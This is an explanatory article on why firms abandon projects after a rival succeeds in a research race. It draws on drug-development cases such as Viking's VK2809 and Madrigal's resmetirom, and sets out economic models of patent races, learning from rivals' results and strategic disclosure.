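# Project abandonment after a rival's success in drug development and other research races

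## How drug races work and what it means to quit one

In a research race, several firms or teams work towards the same result, and the first to finish can reduce the reward left for the others. Once one succeeds, the rest must decide whether to quit, slow down, carry on or speed up. Economists have studied this decision mainly in drug development, where companies often spend a decade or more working in parallel on treatments for the same disease. Scientists, backers of competing technical standards and, more recently, companies that train general-purpose AI models face the same decision.

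Viking Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company, had to decide in 2024 whether to quit a race. It was testing a pill, VK2809, for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. A competitor, Madrigal Pharmaceuticals, had a pill called resmetirom that activates the same liver receptor, thyroid hormone receptor-beta. Viking was partway through a mid-stage trial when Madrigal applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell resmetirom, according to Fierce Biotech's *Terns, trailing rivals, hits in phase 2 NASH trial*. On 14 March 2024, resmetirom became the first drug with FDA approval for MASH, NEJM Journal Watch reported.

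Viking reported its own results soon afterwards. In the best-performing dose group, the disease resolved without further scarring in 75% of patients, against 29% on placebo, but the company's shares fell by about 10%. Its chief executive would not commit to a final round of trials before meeting the FDA, and repeated that he would prefer a larger partner to help run them. By then Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that works in a different way, had also cleared the liver disease in 74% of patients in its own trial. Fierce Biotech's *Viking's MASH drug scored where Madrigal's didn't* quoted one analyst who thought tirzepatide's result and Madrigal's launch looked like "checkmate for everyone else".

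In January 2026 Viking said it would not take VK2809 further itself and offered the drug to other companies, according to Close Concerns' *Viking 1Q26* (2026), a memo from a firm that follows diabetes and obesity companies. Madrigal's approval may have influenced the decision, but any of three other reasons could have been enough. Viking had said all along that it wanted a partner for the last stage, tirzepatide was a potential competitor for the same patients, and Viking's own obesity drug was by then in two late-stage trials with more than 5,600 participants.

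### From the laboratory to approval

Drug development begins with preclinical work, meaning tests in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the drug to people, the developer files an investigational new drug application, and the FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold". Three phases of human trials follow, then a filing for approval and the FDA's decision. In the table, the numbers of participants and the length of a single study come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) provides the success rates, based on 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease between 2014 and 2023. *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Rao, 2015) provides the times for preclinical work and FDA review.

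| Stage | Main purpose | Participants | Typical length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Safety and activity outside humans | None | 1–2 years | – |
| Phase I | Dose and acute side effects | 20–100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase II | First evidence that it works in patients | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 55.0% |
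| FDA review | Decision on sale | – | About 1.5 years | 91.8% |

The four rates multiply to give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. A widely cited 2014 study estimated 10.4%. The decline seems to have levelled off recently. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before.

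The study lengths in the table understate how long a race lasts, because a firm may run several trials in one phase and lose months between them. Rao found that large companies spent an average of 4.6 years in Phase III alone. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for the whole clinical path in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 8.9 years and attributes much of the delay to slow patient recruitment and gaps between trials.

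Estimates of the cost of developing a drug depend heavily on what they include. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at $172.7 million per new drug, $515.8 million with failed drugs included, and $879.3 million with the cost of tying up capital included as well. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) also includes failures and capital costs, and reports a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. A minority of very expensive drugs raises the mean. In the first paper, failures and capital costs make up about four fifths of the $879.3 million, so a company that can recognise a hopeless project early saves a great deal.

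A firm in the middle of a race can't recover what it has already spent, so the relevant cost is what it has yet to spend. The largest item is usually the pivotal trial, the Phase III study on which an approval rests. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite a range of $30 million to $150 million per study. They also announced that the FDA would by default ask for one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the two trials it had traditionally relied on. Confirmatory evidence can include information from other drugs of the same class, so a company trailing an approved drug with the same mechanism may spend less on the final stage of development than the leader did.

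### Why Phase II is the usual point of decision

Phase II has the lowest success rate of any stage and comes just before the most expensive one. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) describes Phase II as a drug's first real test of both safety and efficacy in humans. Chancellor argues that stopping there makes commercial sense because a company can often halt a project with confidence after Phase II, while failures in Phase III cost the most. Firms have also begun to stop earlier. The Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, as companies increasingly looked for signs of benefit in their first trials.

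Phase II results are often hard to interpret, however. The trials are too small to prove that a drug helps, and a modest benefit may come with troublesome side effects. Krieger points out that news about competitors may matter most for such marginal projects, where a firm can't tell from its own data whether to continue.

The 28% success rate is the share of projects that moved on, and a project can stop for reasons unrelated to biology. Chancellor calls lack of market potential a leading cause of discontinuation, particularly in cancer, where many companies develop close copies of each other's drugs. If a developer abandons a sound drug because a rival succeeded first, the success rate falls just as it would if the drug didn't work.

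### What counts as a rival's success

Rival success means a public event showing that a competitor's project works or can legally be sold. Some of these events are more conclusive than others. The start of a late-stage trial is the least conclusive, since it shows only that the competitor thinks the drug is worth the money. An interim result, from a trial still under way, is evidence about the drug itself, but it is based on fewer patients or a shorter period than the final result and may not hold up. A breakthrough therapy designation adds the regulator's opinion. The FDA gives this status to a drug in development whose early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Resmetirom had the designation, as Patient Care Online's *Madrigal's Resmetirom Wins Historic FDA Approval for Noncirrhotic NASH* (2024) noted, so its approval is unlikely to have surprised others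 in the field.

Approval settles the most, because it lets the competitor sell the drug, but it can leave scientific questions open. The FDA gave resmetirom accelerated approval based on the condition of patients' livers after 12 months, a stand-in for the long-term outcomes that matter to patients. Madrigal must still run a study to confirm the benefit, according to epocrates' *FDA approves first treatment for liver fibrosis due to NASH* (2024).

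Competitors can react before a rival's drug is approved. Terns Pharmaceuticals, a third company with a drug that worked by the same mechanism, shelved its liver programme while Madrigal was still waiting for the FDA's decision. A count of exits after the approval on 14 March 2024 would miss it.

### What counts as quitting

Abandonment means ending a project for good before it reaches the market. Pfizer did this on 1 November 2016 with bococizumab, an injection that lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Two drugs with the same mechanism, Amgen's Repatha and Sanofi and Regeneron's Praluent, were already on sale. Pfizer (2016) cited both the clinical data and the "evolving treatment and market landscape". The drug's effect on cholesterol faded over time, and it caused more reactions at the injection site than others in its class, according to Drug Store News' *Pfizer shuts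 down development of PCSK9 inhibitor*. These problems alone were reason enough to stop, so it is unclear how much the rival drugs influenced Pfizer's decision.

More often a firm does something short of quitting. It can slow a project by spending less on it each year, or pause it. It can out-license the drug, selling another company the right to develop it. It can also redirect the drug to a different disease, or leave the project formally open while moving the staff and money elsewhere. Terns did several of these at once. It announced that it would limit "near-term development spend" on its drug for the liver disease MASH, kept considering the molecule for obesity, and turned to two other drugs in Phase I, according to Fierce Biotech's *Terns bows out of MASH race*. It later began looking for partners to take over the molecule, BioSpace's *Terns Turns Away From Obesity Pill After Uncompetitive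 Phase II Profile* reported.

If a better-funded company buys VK2809 and runs the Phase III trials, Madrigal will have a stronger competitor. If nobody does, the project is over, though Viking Therapeutics may never announce it. The company's pipeline page, *Advancing a Pipeline Designed to Support Lasting Progress in Obesity*, lists the drug with a successfully completed Phase IIb trial and no next step.

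Krieger uses the term "zombies" for projects that firms neither advance nor officially discontinue. They are common enough to distort any count of exits. Most Phase II drugs never go further, but in his data, firms with ten or more projects officially terminated only 33% of their Phase II projects, and smaller firms 29%. He also treats each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate project, so a firm that switches a drug to a different disease has ended one project and started another, even if the same scientists keep working on the same molecule.

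### Rivals by market and rivals by technology

Two projects can be rivals because they treat the same disease or because they rely on the same science, and the two do not always go together. A same-market rival is a competitor whose project treats the same disease or serves the same customers. A same-technology rival relies on the same mechanism, whether or not it serves the same market. For drugs, Krieger measures the first by the medical condition and the second by the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, together with what it does to it. Resmetirom's approval reached projects in every combination:

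| Project | Disease | Acts on | Relation to resmetirom |
|---|---|---|---|
| VK2809 (Viking) | MASH | Thyroid hormone receptor-beta | Same market, same technology |
| Tirzepatide (Eli Lilly) | MASH, besides diabetes and obesity | Receptors for two gut hormones | Same market, different technology |
| VK0214 (Viking) | X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare genetic disorder | Thyroid hormone receptor-beta | Different market, same technology |
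| TERN-701 (Terns) | Chronic myeloid leukaemia | A protein that drives the leukaemia | Different market, different technology |

The approval is evidence about VK0214's mechanism and takes away none of its patients. It can take patients from tirzepatide but provides little evidence about that drug's mechanism. In Krieger's data, the drugs in development for the median disease work through more than ten different mechanisms, so a firm will usually have competitors whose results threaten its sales but provide little information about its own drug.

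The first approved drug that works through a given mechanism is "first-in-class". A later entrant is a drug or product that reaches a market after the first one of its kind. Bococizumab would have been a later entrant, behind Repatha and Praluent. Many developers bring a drug to market after a rival has done so first. Of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025, 20 were first-in-class, according to FDA's *DTS 2025 Annual Report*, and the other 26 used a mechanism already on the market. The count leaves out developers who dropped out, so it can't be used to work out what share of trailing firms carry on.

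### Why economists study drugs, and the two forces at work

Unlike most companies, drug companies come close to publishing a list of their projects and when they dropped each one. Disclosure rules and public trial registries make individual projects visible, and each milestone has a date. The sums are also large enough for managers to think hard before continuing a project. Krieger adds that diseases and the science behind them change slowly, so when a firm changes course just after a competitor's news, some other common cause is less likely than in a faster-moving industry.

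Another advantage Rao saw is that the FDA, not the competing firms, decides whether and when a drug may be sold. This makes an approval only slightly more like an experiment, because firms file when they expect to succeed. More than nine in ten filings are approved, so competitors will have guessed most outcomes in advance.

A rival's success reduces what trailing firms can still win, which makes them less willing to continue. This drop in willingness is called the discouragement effect. The residual prize, which is what a firm can still win after another has finished first, may no longer cover the cost of the remaining trials.

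The learning effect is the change in a firm's estimate of its own chances after a rival's result. Two drugs that share a mechanism share some of the risk that it will not work, so the rival's approval that made VK2809 harder to sell also gave Viking more reason to think the drug would succeed in Phase III.

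## Why a firm that has fallen behind may stop

Suppose a company has a drug with a 20% chance of reaching the market. The remaining development will cost $150 million, and the drug will earn $1,000 million if it succeeds. On average, continuing is worth 0.20 × $1,000 million − $150 million = $50 million, so the company should continue. Then a rival wins approval for a drug for the same disease, and the company's drug would now earn only $400 million. If its chance of success is still 20%, continuing is worth 0.20 × $400 million − $150 million = −$70 million, so the company should stop.

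The break-even prize is the remaining cost divided by the chance of success, or 150 / 0.20 = 750. The rival could take up to a quarter of the original prize without changing the decision. This calculation covers only the discouragement effect. Approval of the rival's drug may also raise the company's estimate of its own chances, which would lower the break-even prize.

The calculation leaves out past spending because it is the same either way. If the company has already spent 300, stopping after the rival's approval leaves it with a total loss of 300 and continuing with an average loss of 370, so the difference is still 70. Past spending can matter indirectly, though, if it has reduced the remaining costs. A company that had paid for most of its trial and had only 60 left to spend would break even with a prize of 300, so it would continue for a prize of 400. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races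 and Market Structure*, gives the example of an established firm and a newcomer competing to patent the same product. The patent is worth more to the established firm because it already has a sales network, which the newcomer would have to build.

### The argument in four premises

The general case for quitting rests on four premises:

1. The first firm to finish takes most of the prize.
2. The firm behind can see that it is behind.
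3. Catching up is costly or slow.
4. By stopping, the firm saves the money it has not yet spent.

If all four conditions hold, a firm that is far enough behind will lose money on average by continuing. In the 1980s economists built mathematical models of patent races to work out how far behind a firm must be for this to happen. In some models the follower quits as soon as it is slightly behind, and in others it never quits completely.

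### When the smallest lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) has the harshest result for a firm that is behind. Two firms compete for a patent, and each pays a fixed amount per year while it stays in the race. A firm's hazard rate, its chance of making the discovery in the next short period if nobody has made it yet, rises with its experience. A firm racing alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed until the discovery, both would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier, and neither can work faster than the other.

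In this race the second firm drops out at once, however short the leader's head start. A firm with enough experience can expect to break even while its rival is still competing, and the leader reaches that point first. The follower then can't drive the leader out and still expects a loss, so it has to leave. Because both firms can foresee this, the follower leaves at the start rather than spend money only to postpone its exit. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter epsilon, which mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

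The timing of the discovery depends on luck, so the follower could win if it stayed in the race, and its chance might be almost as good as the leader's. It quits because it can never become more likely to win than the leader. It does so before anyone has made the discovery, so in a race like this one, news that only confirms who is ahead could be enough to end a project.

### What keeps a follower in

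The result changes if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake, the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the research into two stages, with the time a firm takes to finish the first depending partly on luck. A follower may now stay in the race because it could finish the first stage before the leader does. It would then be the favourite to win, and the former leader might quit.

In the two-stage race, a firm may also quit when its rival completes the first stage. A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of (θV − c)/(r + θ), where V is the value of the patent, θ the hazard rate in the second stage, c the running cost of that stage and r the interest rate. If both firms reach it, each expects (θV − c)/(r + 2θ), which is about half as much when r is small. So once one firm completes the first stage, the other's expected reward for reaching the second falls by up to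 half, and it still has to pay for the rest of the first. In one version of the model, the trailing firm continues if its first-stage experience is above a certain threshold and otherwise quits. Drug development resembles this race more than the one-stage version, because a company can lead throughout Phase I and then fail in Phase II.

A follower may also stay in the race if the leader can't see what it is doing. In a third model, each firm learns of the other's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind may take two steps, hoping that the leader will take only one.

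Suppose the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two, the prize is 1,000, and a single step costs 60 while a double step, or sprint, costs 200. In the model, the leader then sprints 60% of the time, and the follower quits 72% of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower's sprint pays off only if the leader takes a single step, which produces a tie and an even chance of the prize. The sprint is therefore worth 0.40 × 500 = 200 on average, which equals its cost. A larger prize would make close rivals compete for longer, but it would not bring back a firm two steps behind. As the delay in information shrinks to zero, the follower again drops out when it is behind by even the smallest gap.

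In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) treat secrecy as a normal feature of patent races. If firms keep their technical improvements secret, a firm may not know it is behind until a rival announces a result. Public trial registries make such surprises less likely in drug development.

Stopping doesn't save money that a firm has already committed to spend. Suppose the company in the opening example has signed contracts to pay 100 of the remaining 150 whether or not it continues. Stopping now saves only 50, while the reduced prize is still worth 0.20 × 400 = 80 on average, so the company should finish the project even though it regrets having started. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms could commit themselves to keep researching, the less experienced firm might even stay in and the leader drop out, because the leader would lose money against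 a rival it couldn't force out.

The first finisher doesn't always take most of the prize, either. Vickers separates "tournaments", which have a winner and losers, from research in which each firm's costs fall gradually as it learns more. In the second kind, a firm that is behind still gains from its own progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a model inspired by AI developers. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and there is no finishing line. Drug races lie somewhere in between, since the many companies that launch a drug after a rival presumably expect to profit from it.

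Firms may also have different reasons for wanting to win. Vickers analyses a race in which an established firm mainly wants to stop a newcomer from entering its market. The threat that the established firm will respond can keep the newcomer out even when the newcomer is closer to the discovery and better at research. A firm with existing sales to protect may therefore stay in a race that a newcomer in the same position would leave.

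### How hard leaders and followers work

In the models so far, being behind means being further from the finish. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets the two firms differ in other ways. They take turns, and each chooses how much to spend on moving forward. If only one firm can afford to reach the finishing line in a single move, the other gives up. A firm that can safely get to that position has therefore also won, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

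In Vickers's account of the model, who that winner is depends on each firm's distance from the finish, the value it puts on the prize, its efficiency at research, and how heavily it discounts future income. A firm further from the finish can still force the other out if it values the prize enough and both firms know this.

This model leaves out luck. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds it and finds that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches the same conclusions for a two-stage race. Vickers calculated effort levels for a similar race with three stages, in which a firm that works harder completes its next stage sooner on average. The table gives each firm's effort for a prize of 1.

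| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

A firm with three stages left makes an effort of 0.299 when its rival also has three left. Its effort falls to 0.190 if the rival is one stage ahead and to 0.069 if the rival is two ahead. The leader also reduces its effort when the other firm is far behind. A firm that needs one more stage wins about 80% of the time against a rival that needs two.

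The follower in this race slows down but never quits, because Vickers assumes that a very small effort costs almost nothing. A Phase III trial can't be run that cheaply. A drug company that wanted to cut its effort by three quarters would probably have to stop or pause the project, so discouragement is more likely to lead to abandonment in drug development than in the model.

A firm that has fallen behind can also choose riskier research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race in which the follower is more likely than the leader to do this, even when the riskier research would take the same effort on average. If both firms take the safe route, the follower will probably finish second, so it has less to lose by taking the risk.

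Experiments support only part of this theory. People seem to compete hardest in close races, but they are slower to give up than the models imply. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* reports a test of the 1987 model. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened, as it should have if followers were giving up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a later experiment in which average effort was highest when the players were level.

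### Competition and the inverted U

A laggard gains less by catching up if the two firms will compete fiercely once they are level. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models this with two firms in each industry, which are either level or one step apart. When they are apart, the leader earns a profit and the laggard earns nothing. When they are level, they can together earn up to as much as a leader would if they collude, but they earn nothing if they compete fully on price.

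Stronger competition makes firms that are level with their rivals try harder and laggards try less hard. Level firms earn less while they stay level, so they have more to gain by pulling ahead. A laggard already earns nothing, and stronger competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it has less to gain by trying. Aghion and colleagues call the effect on level firms the escape-competition effect and the effect on laggards the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

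The model has formulas for both efforts. Let π be the leader's profit, h the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without any research of its own, and Δ the strength of competition, which runs from 0.5 to 1. A level firm's effort is n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, and a laggard's is √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n. Setting π at 0.5 and h at 0.3 for illustration gives these results:

| | Weakest competition (Δ = 0.5) | In between (Δ = 0.725) | Strongest competition (Δ = 1) |
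|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of a level firm | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Effort of a laggard | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of time with one firm ahead | 58% | 67% | 73% |
| Advances per period, including copying | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

The last row rises and then falls, forming the inverted U. When competition is weak, the firms are level more of the time, so stronger competition mostly makes them try harder. When competition is strong, one firm is usually ahead, and further competition mainly discourages the other. The laggard's effort falls as competition increases, by more than a third in this example, but never reaches zero. Free copying helps keep laggards in the race. Whenever the leader advances, they learn to copy its previous technology, so they are never more than one step behind.

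Aghion and colleagues looked for the curve in data on 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting was highest at a moderate level of competition. Because successful innovation can weaken competition, they also used changes in competition caused by outside events, such as privatisations and the European single market, and the curve kept its shape. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they had far fewer observations and the curve was no longer statistically significant.

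Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). Stronger competition led players who were level to invest more in research and laggards to invest less, especially when they had little time left to catch up.

Other studies have found that innovation rises with competition, falls with it, or is unrelated to it. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, attribute some of the disagreement to data that combine all of a firm's projects. A company that drops one project and moves the money to another may show no change in its total research spending or patents, so Garfinkel and Hammoudeh tested the theory on individual drug projects instead.

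## What a rival's success tells a firm about its own chances

In the patent-race models above, firms know how hard the research is, so a rival's progress can only be bad news. Drug companies usually don't know this. A drug may fail because its biological target turns out not to matter for the disease, in which case every other drug with that target will fail too. It may also fail because of a fault in its own molecule. Shared technical risk is the part of the risk of failure common to all projects using the same technology or biological target, and the part that a rival's result can help resolve.

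Krieger gives an example from cancer research. In 2018 Incyte announced the failure of epacodostat, a drug that blocks the enzyme IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of an IDO drug obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, citing "emerging data on the IDO pathway".

Drugs with different mechanisms can also share some risk. In 2016 Eli Lilly was about to report trial results for solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Other companies were trying to stop the body from producing amyloid. Both approaches depended on amyloid driving the disease, so the other companies' odds would have improved if Lilly's trial had succeeded, but it failed.

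### How the estimate changes

The company in the earlier example had a 20% chance of bringing its drug to market. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the technology works at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that the company's version works (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). A rival has a drug based on the same technology, with the same odds. If the technology works, the two drugs succeed or fail independently.

If the rival's drug succeeds, the technology must work. The company's chance of success then rises from 0.20 to 0.50, because the only remaining risk is that its own version fails.

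If the rival's drug fails, there are two possible explanations. The technology may work and the rival's version may not, which had a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Or the technology may not work, which had a probability of 0.60. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares the first explanation with the total:

P(technology works, given the rival's failure) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25

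If the rival fails, the company's own chance of success falls to 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. A failure changes the estimate less than a success does, because failure was already the more likely outcome.

The company must still spend $150 million, and the rival's approval has cut the company's prize from $1,000 million to $400 million. With a 50% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.50 × $400 million − $150 million = $50 million, the same as before the news. For a firm that treats the same disease with a different technology, the chance is still 20%, so the earlier calculation still applies and the firm should stop.

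A project gains value if the firm's chance of success rises by a larger factor than the prize shrinks. In the example both factors are 2.5, so the project's value stays the same. A project that has lost value can still be worth continuing. With a 50% chance of success, the company breaks even at a prize of 300, so it should continue for a prize of 350, even though the project is worth half as much as before.

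How much the chance rises depends on how much of the risk the firms shared. The company starts with a 20% chance in every row of this table, and the last column uses the reduced prize of 400.

| Chance that the technology works | Chance that the company's version works if the technology does | Company's chance after a rival's success | Company's chance after a rival's failure | Value of continuing after a rival's success |
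|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 5% | 170 |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50 |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 18.75% | −50 |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −70 |

A rival's success is most encouraging when the technology was in serious doubt. If everyone already trusted the technology, the success mainly takes away customers.

### Races in which nobody knows how hard the problem is

Early models of learning in research races did not let a firm learn about its own chances from a rival's success. *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987) analyses two firms that become more likely to make a discovery as they gain experience. Each firm learns only from its own experience, at a rate that depends partly on luck. If the firms are otherwise identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out once the leader is well ahead.

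In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) models firms that learn from a rival's progress. The firms don't know their true hazard rate, the rate at which their research is likely to succeed, so they are unsure how hard the research is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the follower is further behind but also has reason to think the work is easier than it had thought.

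ε-preemption is the finding that a follower quits as soon as it is slightly behind. In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain describes Choi's result as the reverse, with the follower speeding up. Choi more cautiously concludes that the outcome depends on which of the two effects is larger.

A rival's apparent success can have this effect even if it isn't real. Hussain recalls that in 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had not checked their experiment, because they believed an Italian team was close to the same discovery. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the work, most of them failed, and research on cold fusion then dwindled. The jump from 20% to 50% in the example assumes that the rival's success is conclusive, so a promising interim result should raise the estimate by less.

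In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study the same two forces in prize competitions and call them the encouragement effect and the competition effect. If everyone knows the goal is attainable, news that somebody is ahead can only discourage the others, but the same news may keep them going if they doubt that anyone can reach it.

Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, tested in a laboratory whether a rival's success encourages players to continue, and found no such effect. Two players raced to solve two puzzles in order, and the winner took the whole prize. The first puzzle had a 100%, 80% or 60% chance of being solvable, depending on the version of the game. In some games, players learned at once when their opponent had solved it. Although this proved that the puzzle had a solution, players who learned of their opponent's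 success usually quit.

The players' behaviour may fit the continuation rule better than it first appears. For a player who began 60% sure that the puzzle was solvable, learning from an opponent's success that it is solvable raises that probability by a factor of only 1.67, while falling one stage behind an equally fast opponent cuts the chance of winning from a half to about a quarter. A player who had already struggled for a while would have been less than 60% sure, so the news should have encouraged that player more. But the experiment mostly covers cases in which the shared risk was modest and the loser got nothing.

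### Why a rival can make a project more valuable

Krieger treats a research project as an option. The firm pays for it in instalments and can stop between them, so it gains from any news that arrives before the next payment. That news usually comes from the firm's own trials, but in Krieger's model it also comes from competitors. Each rival using the same technology runs another experiment, which the firm can learn from without paying for it.

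The running example can show how much this is worth. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of success, and the company will learn the result before it has to spend the 150. If the rival's drug treats the same disease, its success cuts the company's prize from 1,000 to 400. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one includes the chance of the rival's approval from the start.

| Rival | Value if the company must commit before the rival's result | Value if it can decide afterwards |
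|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Same technology, different market | 50 | 70 |
| Same market, different technology | 26 | 40 |
| Same market, same technology | −10 | 10 |

A rival that uses the same technology in a different market makes a company's project more valuable, because the company can see the rival's result before deciding whether to continue. If the rival succeeds, the company has a 50% chance of a prize of 1,000, and continuing is worth 350. If the rival fails, continuing would lose 25 on average, so the company stops. The rival has a 20% chance of success, so the project is worth 0.20 × 350 = 70.

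When the rival also shares the market, the information is still useful, but the competition lowers the project's value by more than the information raises it. The company is most likely to succeed when the rival has also succeeded and taken much of the market. The project would be worth more with such a rival than without one only if the company's prize after the rival's success were still more than 800.

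The model also predicts that firms with the least test evidence of their own will react most to a rival's result. A firm's estimate of its chances is a weighted average of public evidence about the technology and private evidence from its own tests, and the firm gives public evidence less weight as it runs more tests. If a rival's result raises the public estimate by 30 percentage points, a firm that gives public evidence a weight of 80% raises its own estimate by 24 points. A firm further along, which gives it a weight of 20%, raises its estimate by only 6 points.

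A rival's result in the same disease is more informative than one in another disease, because doctors may accept a side effect in a fast-moving illness that they would not accept in a milder one. A rival's success has the largest effect on what a firm can earn when there are few competitors, because one more or one fewer makes little difference in a crowded field.

In the table, a company that can see the rival's result first gains up to 20, which gives it a reason to wait. Bimpikis and colleagues cite research on teams whose members can see each other's results, where each member is tempted to let the others experiment. But delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a race. Waiting would gain it nothing if the delay cut its prize after a same-technology rival's success from 400 to below 300. Moscarini and Squintani (2007) argue in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* that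 the advantage of starting early counteracts the temptation to wait. Krieger thinks that patents, long development times and expensive trials leave drug companies "very little incentive to wait and see".

### What firms can learn from silence

If firms announce their successes promptly, a long silence suggests that the problem may be insoluble. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) shows that firms in this position become more pessimistic, spend less and may eventually leave the race. More competitors make the silence more discouraging, because more teams have tried and failed. Suppose firms start out 40% sure that a technology can work and that, if it can, each team has a hazard rate of 0.3 a year. After two years without a success, a firm working alone should be 27% sure. With two teams the figure is 17%, and with five it is 3%.

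In Hussain's version of this race, a firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the technology could work, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to that. Having more rivals therefore raises each firm's effort at first and lowers it later. Like the follower in Vickers's race, Hussain's firms never quit completely. Malueg and Tsutsui add a fixed running cost, and their firms eventually quit.

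If firms usually report failures, a rival's silence is a good sign. In Krieger's model, the absence of bad news from a rival using the same technology raises a firm's estimate of its own chances, but it also lowers the expected prize if the two share a market. The firm may drop out because of the smaller prize, even though nothing has gone wrong with the science. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) also treats no news as good news, but points out that a company may see neither a competitor's breakthrough nor its quiet exit.

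A firm can also learn from a rival's decision to keep spending. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, each firm has private evidence about how promising the research is, and takes a rival's persistence as a sign that the rival's evidence is good. When the rival quits, the remaining firm learns that it was too optimistic. If the two firms' evidence was similar, the remaining firm quits at once, even without a new trial result, and wishes it had done so earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

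Investment in a research field can also resume after it has stopped. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model investors who decide one after another and whose results arrive after a delay. As time passes without a success, investors become less confident that the research can work. But once investment has stopped for a while, fewer results are pending, so a newcomer is less likely to be beaten. If the delay is long enough, investment stops and then starts again, even though the later investors are more pessimistic than those who stayed out. Without a delay, investment would stop for good once confidence fell below a certain level.

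Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of failed searches had lowered hopes and driven away many competitors. He and Michel Mayor found such a planet in 1995.

### Why firms hide their successes

If a success encourages rivals, the firm that achieves it has a reason to keep it secret. Choi suggests that his model may explain why firms shelve innovations. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, analyse a two-stage race in which firms can hide that they have solved the first stage. A firm that solves it early announces the solution and collects the reward. A firm that solves it later says nothing, to avoid encouraging a rival that is growing pessimistic and may soon quit. A firm that still hasn't solved the first stage after long enough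 quits.

Song and Zhao also find that competition can make a discovery less likely. When the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, two competing firms may each quit too early because they fear they are behind. In that case, one firm working alone would be more likely to finish the whole project.

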